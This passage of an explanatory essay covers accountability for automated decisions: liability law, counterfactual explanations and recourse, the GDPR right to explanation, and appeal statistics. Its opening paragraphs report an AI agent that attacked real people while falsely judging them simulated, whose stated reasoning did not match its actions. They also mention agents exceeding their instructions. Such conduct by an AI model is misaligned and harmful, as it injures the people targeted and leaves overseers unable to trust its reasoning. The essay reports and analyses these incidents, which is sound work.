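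AISI did more than many organisations might have done by coming forward, explaining its mistakes and contacting the people it had affected. But it investigated its own conduct and decided what to publish, although it said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), Britain's minister for AI, told Parliament in September that established security measures and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement announced £115 million for two programmes, one of which will help the government respond to incidents involving agents, but offered nothing to those the agents had targeted.

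A less forthcoming organisation might have stayed silent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten critical gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting and inadequate liability and redress.

### When software leaves better evidence

A human decision can be harder to trace than a machine's. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues make this argument about discrimination in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). Suppose an employer rejects a woman and says another candidate seemed a better fit. The employer may even believe it, and nobody can repeat the interview with an otherwise identical man. If software rejected her, an investigator could find out what it was designed to predict and which data it learned from. They could also change details of her application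 and see whether the score moved.

Kleinberg and colleagues add the condition that the law must make firms keep this material and let investigators examine it. Even then, the test of changing "female" to "male" on the form would reveal nothing if the software had penalised her for a career break that mothers are more likely to take.

The follow-up to AISI's incident supports their argument in one respect. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and ran it again. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Its written reasoning was therefore poor evidence of why it acted, much as an employer's explanation can be. But the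 researchers could repeat the situation and observe what the model did, which no investigator can do with a human suspect.

A simulation may still differ from the original in ways that affect the model's behaviour. The researchers also worked with AISI, which was interested in how far the model was to blame and how far the test was. They found similar results in models from other developers.

The airline could use the same method to find out whether its agent often moves passengers without their agreement, but Tom could not, because he has no access to the agent. Software's advantage as a source of evidence helps only those who can run it. People who appeal against a platform's decisions often lack such evidence too.

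### The moral crumple zone

Even with good evidence, investigators may trace an action no further than the nearest human. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, a human with little control may absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) includes the case of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying.

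The Uber crash of 2018 partly fits the idea. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she bore some of the blame, but they also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and for failing to guard against drivers becoming complacent. Only the driver faced criminal punishment, but the victim's family was able to get money from Uber through a settlement reached within two weeks of the crash.

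Experiments suggest that many people blame the human driver most for crashes in partly automated cars. Participants in a study by Beckers and colleagues (2022) did so even though they recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash. Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a human driver and an automated one both made mistakes, people blamed the human more.

However, people sometimes blame the machine instead of a person. In *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (2020), Hohenstein and Jung had pairs of people exchange messages using AI-suggested replies. When a conversation went badly, participants gave the AI some of the blame they would otherwise have given their partner. The difference may arise because a driver has a recognised duty to supervise the car, whereas nobody expects a person to supervise a suggested reply. All three studies measured opinions, not the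 decisions of courts or accident investigators.

Elish's idea also shows a risk of adding checkpoints. If the airline's agent had asked Priya "Shall I proceed?", the airline could later tell Tom that she had approved the change. Each approval button creates a person to blame, even if that person lacks the information needed to refuse. Investigators should therefore check whether an overseer could realistically have stopped the action before they hold that person responsible.

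### Liability without a culprit

The law can make a company pay without first identifying a guilty employee. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would rule out the argument Rivers thought Air Canada was making.

AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable. The person harmed still has to prove a claim such as negligence, and defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that another company was at fault. An airline and its software supplier could therefore go on blaming each other.

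The defence that a harm was unforeseeable may be getting weaker. Matthias argued that it would be unjust to hold people responsible for what a learning machine does unpredictably. But Blycha and colleagues point out that courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact way it came about was. They argue that deployers ought to know about this kind of harm because of published incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions.

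A California case may test how much care the law requires. On November 16, 2026, the state sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The accusation concerns the company's own conduct, so the state does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attacks.

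The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further by treating software as a product and making manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects, even when they are not at fault. It resembles strict moral answerability, although it requires payment instead of an explanation. If an update causes a robot lawnmower to injure a child, the manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that the mower was safe when it left the factory, because the manufacturer controlled the update. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can claim against the importer.

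Because companies hold most of the evidence, the directive also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose what it has once the family has presented a plausible claim. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the mower was defective. A court can also presume a defect if the family shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions. In most cases they also keep a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, and they may well try to use this defence when a system has learned something unexpected.

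Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date, so claims over older ones will stay under the 1985 rules. It also covers only certain losses, mainly injury, damage to property and the destruction of personal data. Moffatt's fare and Bauserman's false debt would fall outside it because both were purely financial losses. Most of what Tom lost at the airport would also fall outside it.

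In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that do depend on fault, such as one by a job applicant harmed by careless use of hiring software. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew the proposal later that year.

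The applicant now has to rely on national liability law or, if the software discriminated, on equality law, which already shifts part of the burden of proof to the employer. In the United States, a federal court in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) allowed a rejected applicant to pursue a claim against the supplier of the screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent.

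## How a person can challenge a decision or change the next one

A lawsuit can take years, and someone whose bank has just refused them a loan may simply want a different answer. Suppose Maria's bank approves a loan if

0.5 × income in thousands + 2 × years in current job − 3 × missed payments ≥ 18.

Maria earns 30,000, has been in her job for two years and has one missed payment on record. Her score is 15 + 4 − 3 = 16, so the bank refuses.

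Maria could seek recourse, which means accepting the decision and trying to qualify next time. With 4,000 more in income, or one more year in the job, she would score exactly 18. Contestation means challenging the decision itself. If Maria never missed a payment and can prove the record is false, her score becomes 19 and the bank should approve her now.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that recourse treats the decision as correct, while contestation treats it as possibly wrong. If Maria's record of a missed payment is false and she follows the recourse advice, she will wait a year for a loan she already qualifies for, and the false record will stay in her file. If she did miss the payment, disputing the record will waste her time.

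### Counterfactual explanations

Much of the research on recourse builds on *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) suggested that companies tell people what would have had to be different for a better result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000. The lender does not have to explain how its model works. Wachter and colleagues hoped such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change.

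To find a counterfactual, a computer looks for the smallest change that gives the desired result. It searches for altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, and y′ is the score the applicant wants. The first term penalises missing that score, and the second penalises moving far from the real data. The computer raises λ until the score is close enough.

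The distance d needs a common scale for income and years in a job. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the median. If this is 10,000 for income and 4 for years, Maria's extra 4,000 counts as 0.4 and her extra year as 0.25, so the extra year is the smaller change.

The search can also suggest impossible values. Unless someone restricts it to whole numbers, it might return a result in which Maria would qualify with a third of a missed payment. Wachter and colleagues ran into this problem with a model that predicted law students' grades. Their data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and the search suggested fractions and negative numbers. After they limited it to 0 and 1, the counterfactuals changed black students' race to white but left white students' race unchanged. This showed that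 the model's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the predictions are independent of race, because it describes only one of many ways to get a different result.

### The cheapest change a person can make

Telling people to change their race is useless as advice. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore limited the search to changes that people can make. For a model that stays fixed, they look for the set of changes, a, that solves this problem:

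minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x).

Here f gives +1 for approval, and A(x) is the set of changes open to someone with data x. Maria's income can rise and her years in the job can increase one at a time, but she cannot undo a missed payment. Ustun and colleagues call the resulting list of options a "flipset". Maria's would look like this:

| What to change | Now | Needed |
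|---|---|---|
| Income | 30,000 | 34,000 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 3 |

American lenders must already tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for a denial, but a reason such as "insufficient income" does not show how much income would be enough. A flipset lists specific changes that would reverse the decision, such as raising income to a given amount. If no permitted change would work, the method can prove that none exists.

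The advice holds only while the model stays the same. If the bank raises its cutoff to 19 while Maria works another year, her 18 will no longer be enough. Later research has examined whether advice survives such changes, whether it is equally useful to different groups, and whether it leaks private data. A 2025 paper by König and colleagues studies "performative validity", or whether advice stays valid once people act on it. For example, if thousands of applicants stay in their jobs an extra year to qualify, job tenure may no longer predict repayment as well, and the bank may give it less weight.

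### When one change causes another

The quickest way for Maria to earn 4,000 more may be to change jobs. But her years in her current job would then reset to zero, and her score would fall to 17 + 0 − 3 = 14. To qualify right after the move, she would need an income of 42,000.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, explain the general problem. A counterfactual describes a person whom the model would approve, but not how to become that person. They propose searching for the cheapest action instead, using a causal model, a set of equations for how the features affect one another. Suppose that pay at Maria's company starts at 26,000 and rises by 1,000 a year. The calculation has three steps:

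1. Work out what is particular to Maria. The pay scale predicts 28,000 after two years, so she earns 2,000 more than expected.
2. Make the change, which is to set her years in the job to three.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. The scale now predicts 29,000, so Maria would earn 31,000.

Her score would be 15.5 + 6 − 3 = 18.5, half a point higher than the flipset implied.

Karimi and colleagues tested the method on German credit data, using 50 people a model had rated as risky. The changes recommended by earlier methods were on average 39 percent larger than theirs with one type of model and 65 percent larger with another, measured relative to each feature's range. One man would have had to wait six years under the earlier approach, compared with waiting one year and borrowing $800 less under theirs. The measure may not match how hard people find the changes.

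The bank would also need the right causal model. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that researchers may learn one from data by assuming no hidden common causes, but that this assumption can be unrealistic. If poor health has kept both Maria's pay and her time in the job low, a bank that does not know this may misjudge how another year in the job would affect her pay.

### People whom no permitted change can help

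Ruth is retired and has a fixed pension of 34,000. She has never missed a payment, but the bank counts retired people as having zero years in a job, so she scores 17. Software that treats each feature separately might advise her to spend a year in her current job, although she doesn't have one.

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding people like Ruth. The method uses rules about which changes are possible to list every combination of features a person could reach, called the reachable set. It then runs the model on each combination. If every result is a refusal, the person has no recourse. Ruth can only keep her present data or add missed payments, which would lower her score. The method works with any type of model because it needs only the model's decisions.

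Even the most accurate model may shut people out in this way. In an invented example by Kothari and colleagues, a model refuses all 42 applicants who are over 60 and have applied before. This gives the fewest errors, because 27 of them would not repay and only 15 would. But none of the 42 can become younger or undo an earlier application.

Kothari and colleagues also tested three types of model on real credit data. XGBoost and random forests both combine many decision trees.

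| Credit data | No recourse: logistic regression | No recourse: XGBoost | No recourse: random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| Give Me Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The percentages are shares of the people each model refused. On the FICO data, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender could shut out fewer people by choosing XGBoost. No type of model was best on all three datasets, so a lender would have to test its own.

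Two older tools gave impossible advice to between 2.2 and 57.7 percent of the refused applicants, depending on the tool, data and model. An applicant might spend months trying to follow such advice before discovering that it could never work.

The method probably undercounts the people who have no recourse in practice. It accounts only for limits that apply to everyone, such as the fact that age cannot decrease, so it may count someone as having recourse even if they would have to triple their income. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag harmful models, not to certify that a model is safe. It also requires features with discrete values, such as age in whole years, and actions whose effects are certain.

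A lender is unlikely to discover the problem from its own repayment records, because Ruth never gets a chance to show that she would have repaid.

### Why recourse matters

In 2020 Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano argued that recourse is a basic good. Huang and Grote (2026) summarise the argument in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, writing that people can plan their lives only if institutions are regular, understandable and open to correction. Maria may want the loan to train for a better job, which would later let her buy a home. She can sensibly plan this only if she can trust that one refusal will not end the plan.

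Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's definition, which Karimi and colleagues quote, requires that recourse work "across a range of counterfactual scenarios". Maria would therefore need some way to qualify for the loan even if a different officer had handled her file or her employer had frozen her pay. If she gets the loan only because a sympathetic officer makes an exception, she does not have recourse in this sense, since another officer might have refused.

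The range must have a limit, because no lender can promise a loan to someone who permanently loses all income. The argument is more convincing if it claims only that ordinary bad luck should not leave a person without any route to a loan. It also doesn't specify how hard that route may be. Huang and Grote describe a second argument, by Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, that recommendations should give people real and varied options. Waiting a year is a real option for Maria, but not for someone whose contract ends in six months.

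Recourse has drawbacks too. A lender that chooses which changes to recommend can steer how people work and spend. Recourse also leaves the applicant to make the changes, which is unfair if the lender made the mistake.

### Why explanations rarely overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues found an applicant in the German credit data whom their model refused a loan of 1,344. It would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for 38 more should help, and the applicant might well use this to argue that the refusal was a mistake. But the argument proves less than it seems to:

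1. The two applications are almost identical, so they should get the same decision.
2. The model decides them differently.
3. At least one of the decisions is therefore wrong.

The approval could be the wrong decision, rather than the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a refusal "somewhere contestable", meaning that there is an error either in the applicant's case or in one close to it. Any cutoff also separates people who are nearly the same. Maria's bank would refuse her at an income of 33,900 and approve her at 34,000, but that gives her no reason to think the bank was wrong to refuse her at 30,000.

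They prove similar limits for two other common explanation methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME approximates a model near one person's data with a simple weighted sum. If a weight has the wrong sign, some nearby estimate may be wrong, but every decision could still be right. Anchors looks for conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision. If those conditions conflict with a good reason to decide otherwise, there is again an error somewhere nearby.

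Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify overturning a decision. They judge decisions by the lender's own standards, including how much risk of default it accepts, and leave aside whether those standards are fair.

- Wrong data: Maria shows that she made the payment, and the same formula then gives 19. The bank can hardly object without doubting its own formula. Not every error matters, though. If Maria earned 26,000, correcting the record would raise her score from 14 to 17 and the refusal would stand.
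- Overruling evidence: Maria brings something the formula ignores, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a lender who makes the best use of additional evidence makes no more mistakes on average. But the bank has no formula for such a contract, so somebody has to judge how much it should count.
- Predictive multiplicity: the bank could have built other models that are just as good, and some of them would approve Maria.

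To put the argument from predictive multiplicity in numbers, suppose the bank trains ten equally good models, and four approve Maria's loan while six refuse it. Six are wrong if she should get the loan and four are wrong if she should not, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 percent chance of being wrong about her. But this minimum is the smaller of the two shares, so it can never exceed 50 percent and is not enough to show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. The argument therefore seems a better reason for a person to review the case than for the bank to reverse its decision.

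### What counterfactuals can still do

Huang and Grote set a lower standard. They count a decision as contestable if a person can get evidence strong enough to trigger a review, even if it isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, some counterfactuals are very useful. If Maria learned that the bank would have approved her had she been a man, she would have good grounds to demand a review, even if many other changes would also have led to approval.

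The counterfactuals that help with recourse are usually useless for showing discrimination, because they involve features people can change and discrimination often concerns features they can't. A lender could give Maria accurate advice about her income without ever revealing that her sex affected the decision.

Giving Maria every relevant counterfactual would be difficult. A model might approve her if she were a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would make no difference. A full check therefore has to test every combination of changes, which means seven tests for three yes-or-no characteristics and 1,023 for ten. If the lender chooses which counterfactuals to disclose, it can leave out those that would embarrass it.

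Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find false data. Maria would spot the error at once if the bank told her that she would have qualified with no missed payments, but not if it told her only that she needed another 4,000 in income. Huang and Grote think lenders should instead show people their records and ask whether the data is correct.

For other disputes, they propose letting people choose the counterfactuals themselves by putting a limited number of questions to the model. Maria could ask what the decision would be if she were a man, or if she had no missed payments. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend this kind of access.

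A company has to limit the answers it gives because they may reveal private data or the model itself. If the bank returned exact scores, Maria could work out all three weights in its formula from four scores, one for her own data and three for versions of it that each change a different feature. Real models are more complicated, but a company may still worry that competitors will copy them.

Many people would not know what to ask. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could help, which would make challenges more effective but also more expensive. They leave open how much cost is acceptable.

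### Facts, rules, reasons and a judge

*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes contestation as an argument in which both sides may present facts and reasons. It distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. The bank's explanation is that Maria scored 16 and needed 18. Its justification might be that people with missed payments often get into debt they cannot afford.

For a real chance of success, Maria needs four things:

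- Facts: the data the bank used, and her own proof that she paid.
- Rules: the formula and cutoff, or at least how much the missed payment counted against her.
- Reasons: why the bank thinks the rule is acceptable, so that she can argue against it.
- A judge: somebody other than the system, with authority to correct the record and change the decision.

The reasons matter most when the data are correct. Suppose Maria did miss the payment, but only because the bank's website had failed that day. The formula would still give 16. She would have to argue that the bank should not penalise customers for its own failures, and rerunning the formula could not settle that. Diakopoulos argues that AI systems cannot and should not decide such arguments about themselves.

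Wachter and colleagues describe four ways a company could handle a challenge. A person could make a new decision, either without the software or taking its assessment into account. A person could also check the data and let the software decide again, or the software could decide again alone. Checking the data first would be enough to deal with the false payment. If the software reran on the same data, Maria would still score 16.

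Companies may also resist. Diakopoulos cites research by Pi and colleagues on dozens of real disputes, in which operators denied responsibility, withheld information or delayed. Groups can sustain a challenge longer than one person can. They may also discover problems an individual would miss, such as a supplier sending the bank the same false record about hundreds of customers.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

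In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The regulation uses the word "explanation" only in a recital, an introductory passage without binding force. Article 15 does entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, which Wachter and colleagues took to mean a general description of the system, not the reasons for a particular decision.

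The EU Court of Justice took a broader view on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused to give a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good. According to Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, an Austrian court had already found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved.

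The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of how an automated decision about them was made, and that the explanation must let them understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must concisely and intelligibly explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, according to a passage quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

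The CJEU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) also suggests that it could be enough to tell a person how far the result would have changed if their data had been different. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. But if Maria's bank told her only what a higher income would have done, she would not learn about the false payment and could not challenge it. To enable a challenge, an explanation would have to tell her which data counted against her.

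If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must disclose the protected information to a court or supervisory authority, which assesses how much the person may see, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. Maria may not need the secret part, such as the weights in the formula, because she only needs to see the payment record to prove that it is false.

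Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may also entitle people to test a model with different data or learn whether equally good models would give different results for them. The ruling does not establish either right.

Enforcing the right can take a long time. The Vienna court referred CK's case in February 2022, and the ruling came three years later. Few people would pursue a €10-a-month phone contract that far, so the ruling will help most customers only if companies give a proper explanation when first asked.

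## What happens to appeals when decisions number in the millions

Courts spent years on CK's €10-a-month phone contract. An insurer or social media company that makes millions of decisions a year can't give each one that much attention, so most people have to rely on an appeals process built for large numbers. The share of wrong decisions that such a process puts right is the product of five rates, each measured among the cases that got through the stage before:

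| Stage | Rate | Cases remaining from 10,000 wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Notice: the person learns of the decision and how to appeal | 0.8 | 8,000 |
| Filing: the person appeals | 0.12 | 960 |
| Evidence: the reviewer gets what is needed to judge the case | 0.9 | 864 |
| Review: the reviewer reaches the right answer | 0.9 | 778 |
| Remedy: the organisation carries out the new decision | 0.9 | 700 |

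So the process corrects about 7 percent of the errors. The rates are invented, though the filing rate is close to that of a large American health insurance programme. Perfecting the last three stages would raise the share of errors corrected to only 9.6 percent, while doubling the filing rate would raise it to 14 percent if reviewers could keep up.

### When appeals outnumber reviewers

Suppose an agency receives 600 appeals a day and has enough staff to decide 500. The queue grows by 100 a day and reaches 36,500 after a year, which is 73 days' work. If the agency then hires enough people to decide 600 a day, the queue stops growing but doesn't shrink, and a new appeal still waits about two months. To clear the queue within another year, the agency would have to decide 700 a day.

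It could also tell its staff to work faster. If they reviewed 600 appeals a day but their rate of correct reviews fell from 0.9 to 0.75, the share of errors corrected would fall from 7 percent to 5.8 percent. The queue would look better, but people whose appeals were wrongly rejected would be hard to find in the agency's statistics.

### The same error everywhere

The calculation treats each wrong decision as a separate event. But several organisations may use the same software, or different software that tends to make mistakes on the same cases, a pattern known as correlated error. If ten companies use the same model and it wrongly rejects someone at all ten, that person would have to win ten appeals.

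*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million job applications that one company, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each position, a model compared their play with that of current employees and either recommended them or did not. The paper treats a missing recommendation as a rejection, since recruiters were unlikely to consider those applicants further. The company kept each person's results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant at several employers.

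The models rejected 41.8 percent of applications on average. If their decisions had been independent, about 3 percent of people who applied to four positions would have been rejected for all four, and about one in 6,000 of those who applied to ten would have been rejected for all ten. The actual figures were 10 percent and 4 percent. My comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get, but after allowing for each position's rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues still found that more people were rejected for every position they applied to than chance would produce.

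They could not tell whether the rejections were wrong, because they had no separate measure of how good the applicants were. Someone unsuited to ten jobs should get ten rejections. But when pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of them. Many people whom the software rejected everywhere they applied might therefore have got through elsewhere.

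In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that shared software shuts out more people overall. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without one however the employers rank them. Shared software changes who the ten are, and it might make discrimination easier to detect because there is only one ranking to examine. This argument works well when the number of jobs is fixed, but less well for bank accounts or benefits. If every bank in a city relies on the same false fraud warning, the person it names may be unable to open an account anywhere, and nobody else gains an account as a result.

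Buying software from different companies may not do much to prevent the same person from being rejected everywhere. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, while random guessing would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common. The paper also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, around 20 percent got none.

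### Appeals against social media platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people a right to appeal when a platform removes a post or closes an account. They complain to the platform first, free of charge, and can then go to an independent dispute body. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems in two years, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them.

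That is almost 50 million corrections, far more than courts could have made. But reversal rates vary so much between services that it is hard to say what they measure. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blogger's tally of the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025, gives rates of 9.6 percent for YouTube, 46.2 percent for TikTok and 93.5 percent for the online retailer SHEIN. YouTube may have made better initial decisions or been less willing to change them. Services also define a complaint differently, and Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints without giving outcomes.

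Very few people go further. The same tally includes 14,989 disputes before independent bodies in those six months, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms decided.

### Winning by default

One of these bodies is Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms. According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, it received more than 24,000 disputes that year. About 12,400 were eligible, and it decided 10,285 of them:

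| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decided for the user by default, because the platform sent no content | 7,378 | 72% |
| Reviewed and decided against the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed and decided for the platform | 1,193 | 12% |

If a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user without seeing it. The centre's decisions are not binding, so the account may stay closed even after the user wins. Decisions took 65 days on average.

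People who had lost their accounts fared worst. By the end of March 2026, the centre had more than 5,000 eligible suspension cases and had reviewed the content in fewer than 150. It writes that platforms are "unable or unwilling" to send the rest, and that they sometimes say they cannot find the content even when the user has supplied all the agreed details. The centre overturned 35 percent of the suspensions it reviewed, compared with 59 percent of all the decisions it reviewed. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that platforms are more careful about suspensions, because they may have sent the content in the cases they expected to win.

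Defaults also make the overall figures misleading. In the blogger's tally, independent bodies decided against the platform in 85.5 percent of disputes. At Appeals Centre Europe the figure would be 88 percent, but four in five of those decisions were defaults. If other bodies have a similar share of defaults, most of the 85.5 percent reflects missing evidence rather than a finding that the platform was wrong.

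Platforms don't always carry out decisions against them, even after a full review. In December 2025, a Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude that had been blurred to comply with its rules. The centre sided with the photographer, and Meta, which owns Facebook, restored the picture in March. But the centre also sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups, mostly about hate speech that the platforms had left up. It knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

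A study for the European Commission, summarised in *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, lists both problems, exchanging case information and carrying out decisions, among five areas that need work. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, it made a set of promises from Meta binding on November 30, 2026, and the company has four months to make reporting and internal complaints easier on Facebook and Instagram. These changes could lead more people to appeal, but they would not by themselves get more evidence to the independent bodies.

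Fees are another of the five areas. All eleven certified bodies are free to users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) argues that this arrangement rewards quantity over quality. Users choose which body hears their case, so any body that charges them will lose business to those that don't. In the laboratory experiment that helped inspire the system, users paid a fee and got it back if they won.

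Sullivan and colleagues' point about incentives is reasonable, although they write from the experience of a partnership that convenes the platforms, which would save money if fewer people filed. With a refundable fee of €10, someone with a 90 percent chance of winning would expect to lose €1 in fees, and someone with a 10 percent chance €9. But people often don't know how good their case is, and some cannot spare €10 for two months. A fee also wouldn't make platforms send the content, so it wouldn't address defaults.

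### Denied treatment in the United States

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans for people covered by Medicare, the American government's health programme mainly for older people. They often require "prior authorization", meaning that the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from a health policy research organisation, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers overturned 80.7 percent of those, again in full or in part. Multiplying the two,

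0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093,

so insurers reversed about 9 percent of all denials. Nobody appealed against the other 3.6 million, or 88.5 percent.

Appeal rates differed widely between companies. People appealed 19.9 percent of denials at CVS Health but only 1.6 percent at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals. Some of those who did not appeal had probably been correctly denied or had agreed with their doctor on another treatment, while others may have been too ill to appeal.

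KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives an overturn rate of 67 percent for 2025. This rate is not directly comparable with the 2024 figure, so the difference does not show that insurers became stricter with appeals or more accurate in their denials. The 2024 figure covers all Medicare Advantage insurers, while the 2025 figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest ones. KFF also had to weight the 2025 percentages by each plan's enrolment when averaging them, because insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals.

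Weighting by enrolment can greatly change the average overturn rate. Suppose one insurer has 900,000 members and overturns 50 of 100 appeals, while another has 100,000 members and overturns 810 of 900. Together they overturn 86 percent of appeals, but the average of their overturn rates, weighted by enrolment, is 54 percent.

The 2025 figures are more useful for comparing types of insurance. The overturn rate was 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 percent in the federal insurance marketplace. Neither has automatic outside medical review. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. A government inspector has suggested that Medicare Advantage insurers may look more closely at appeals because they know their rejections will be reviewed. The three groups of patients need different treatments,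 so the comparison is only suggestive, but automatic review is attractive because patients get it without having to do anything more.

Insurers use AI to help review some requests. The figures do not separate denials made with software from those made by people alone, so they cannot show that automation causes more wrongful denials. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage insurers to report how many requests they approved or denied using such technology.

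### What a reversal rate can prove

An overturn rate of 80.7 percent doesn't mean 80.7 percent of all denials were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, as in Michigan. KFF also points out that the original request may have lacked a document the insurer needed, so the denial could have been right on the evidence at the time.

Reversals can still establish a minimum number of errors. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, who work at Meta, show how this would work for content moderation. Suppose R is the number of removals that a platform reverses on appeal, and ε is the share of those reversals that do not reflect a real mistake, for example because the user supplied new evidence. The number of wrongful removals, F, must then satisfy

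F ≥ (1 − ε) × R.

In one example, a platform removes a million posts and has said that no more than 3 percent of its removals will be wrong. It then reverses 47,000 of them, or 4.7 percent. It has therefore missed its target unless more than 36 percent of the reversals restored posts that had been rightly removed. This holds however many people with good cases never appealed, because any further errors would only raise the error rate.

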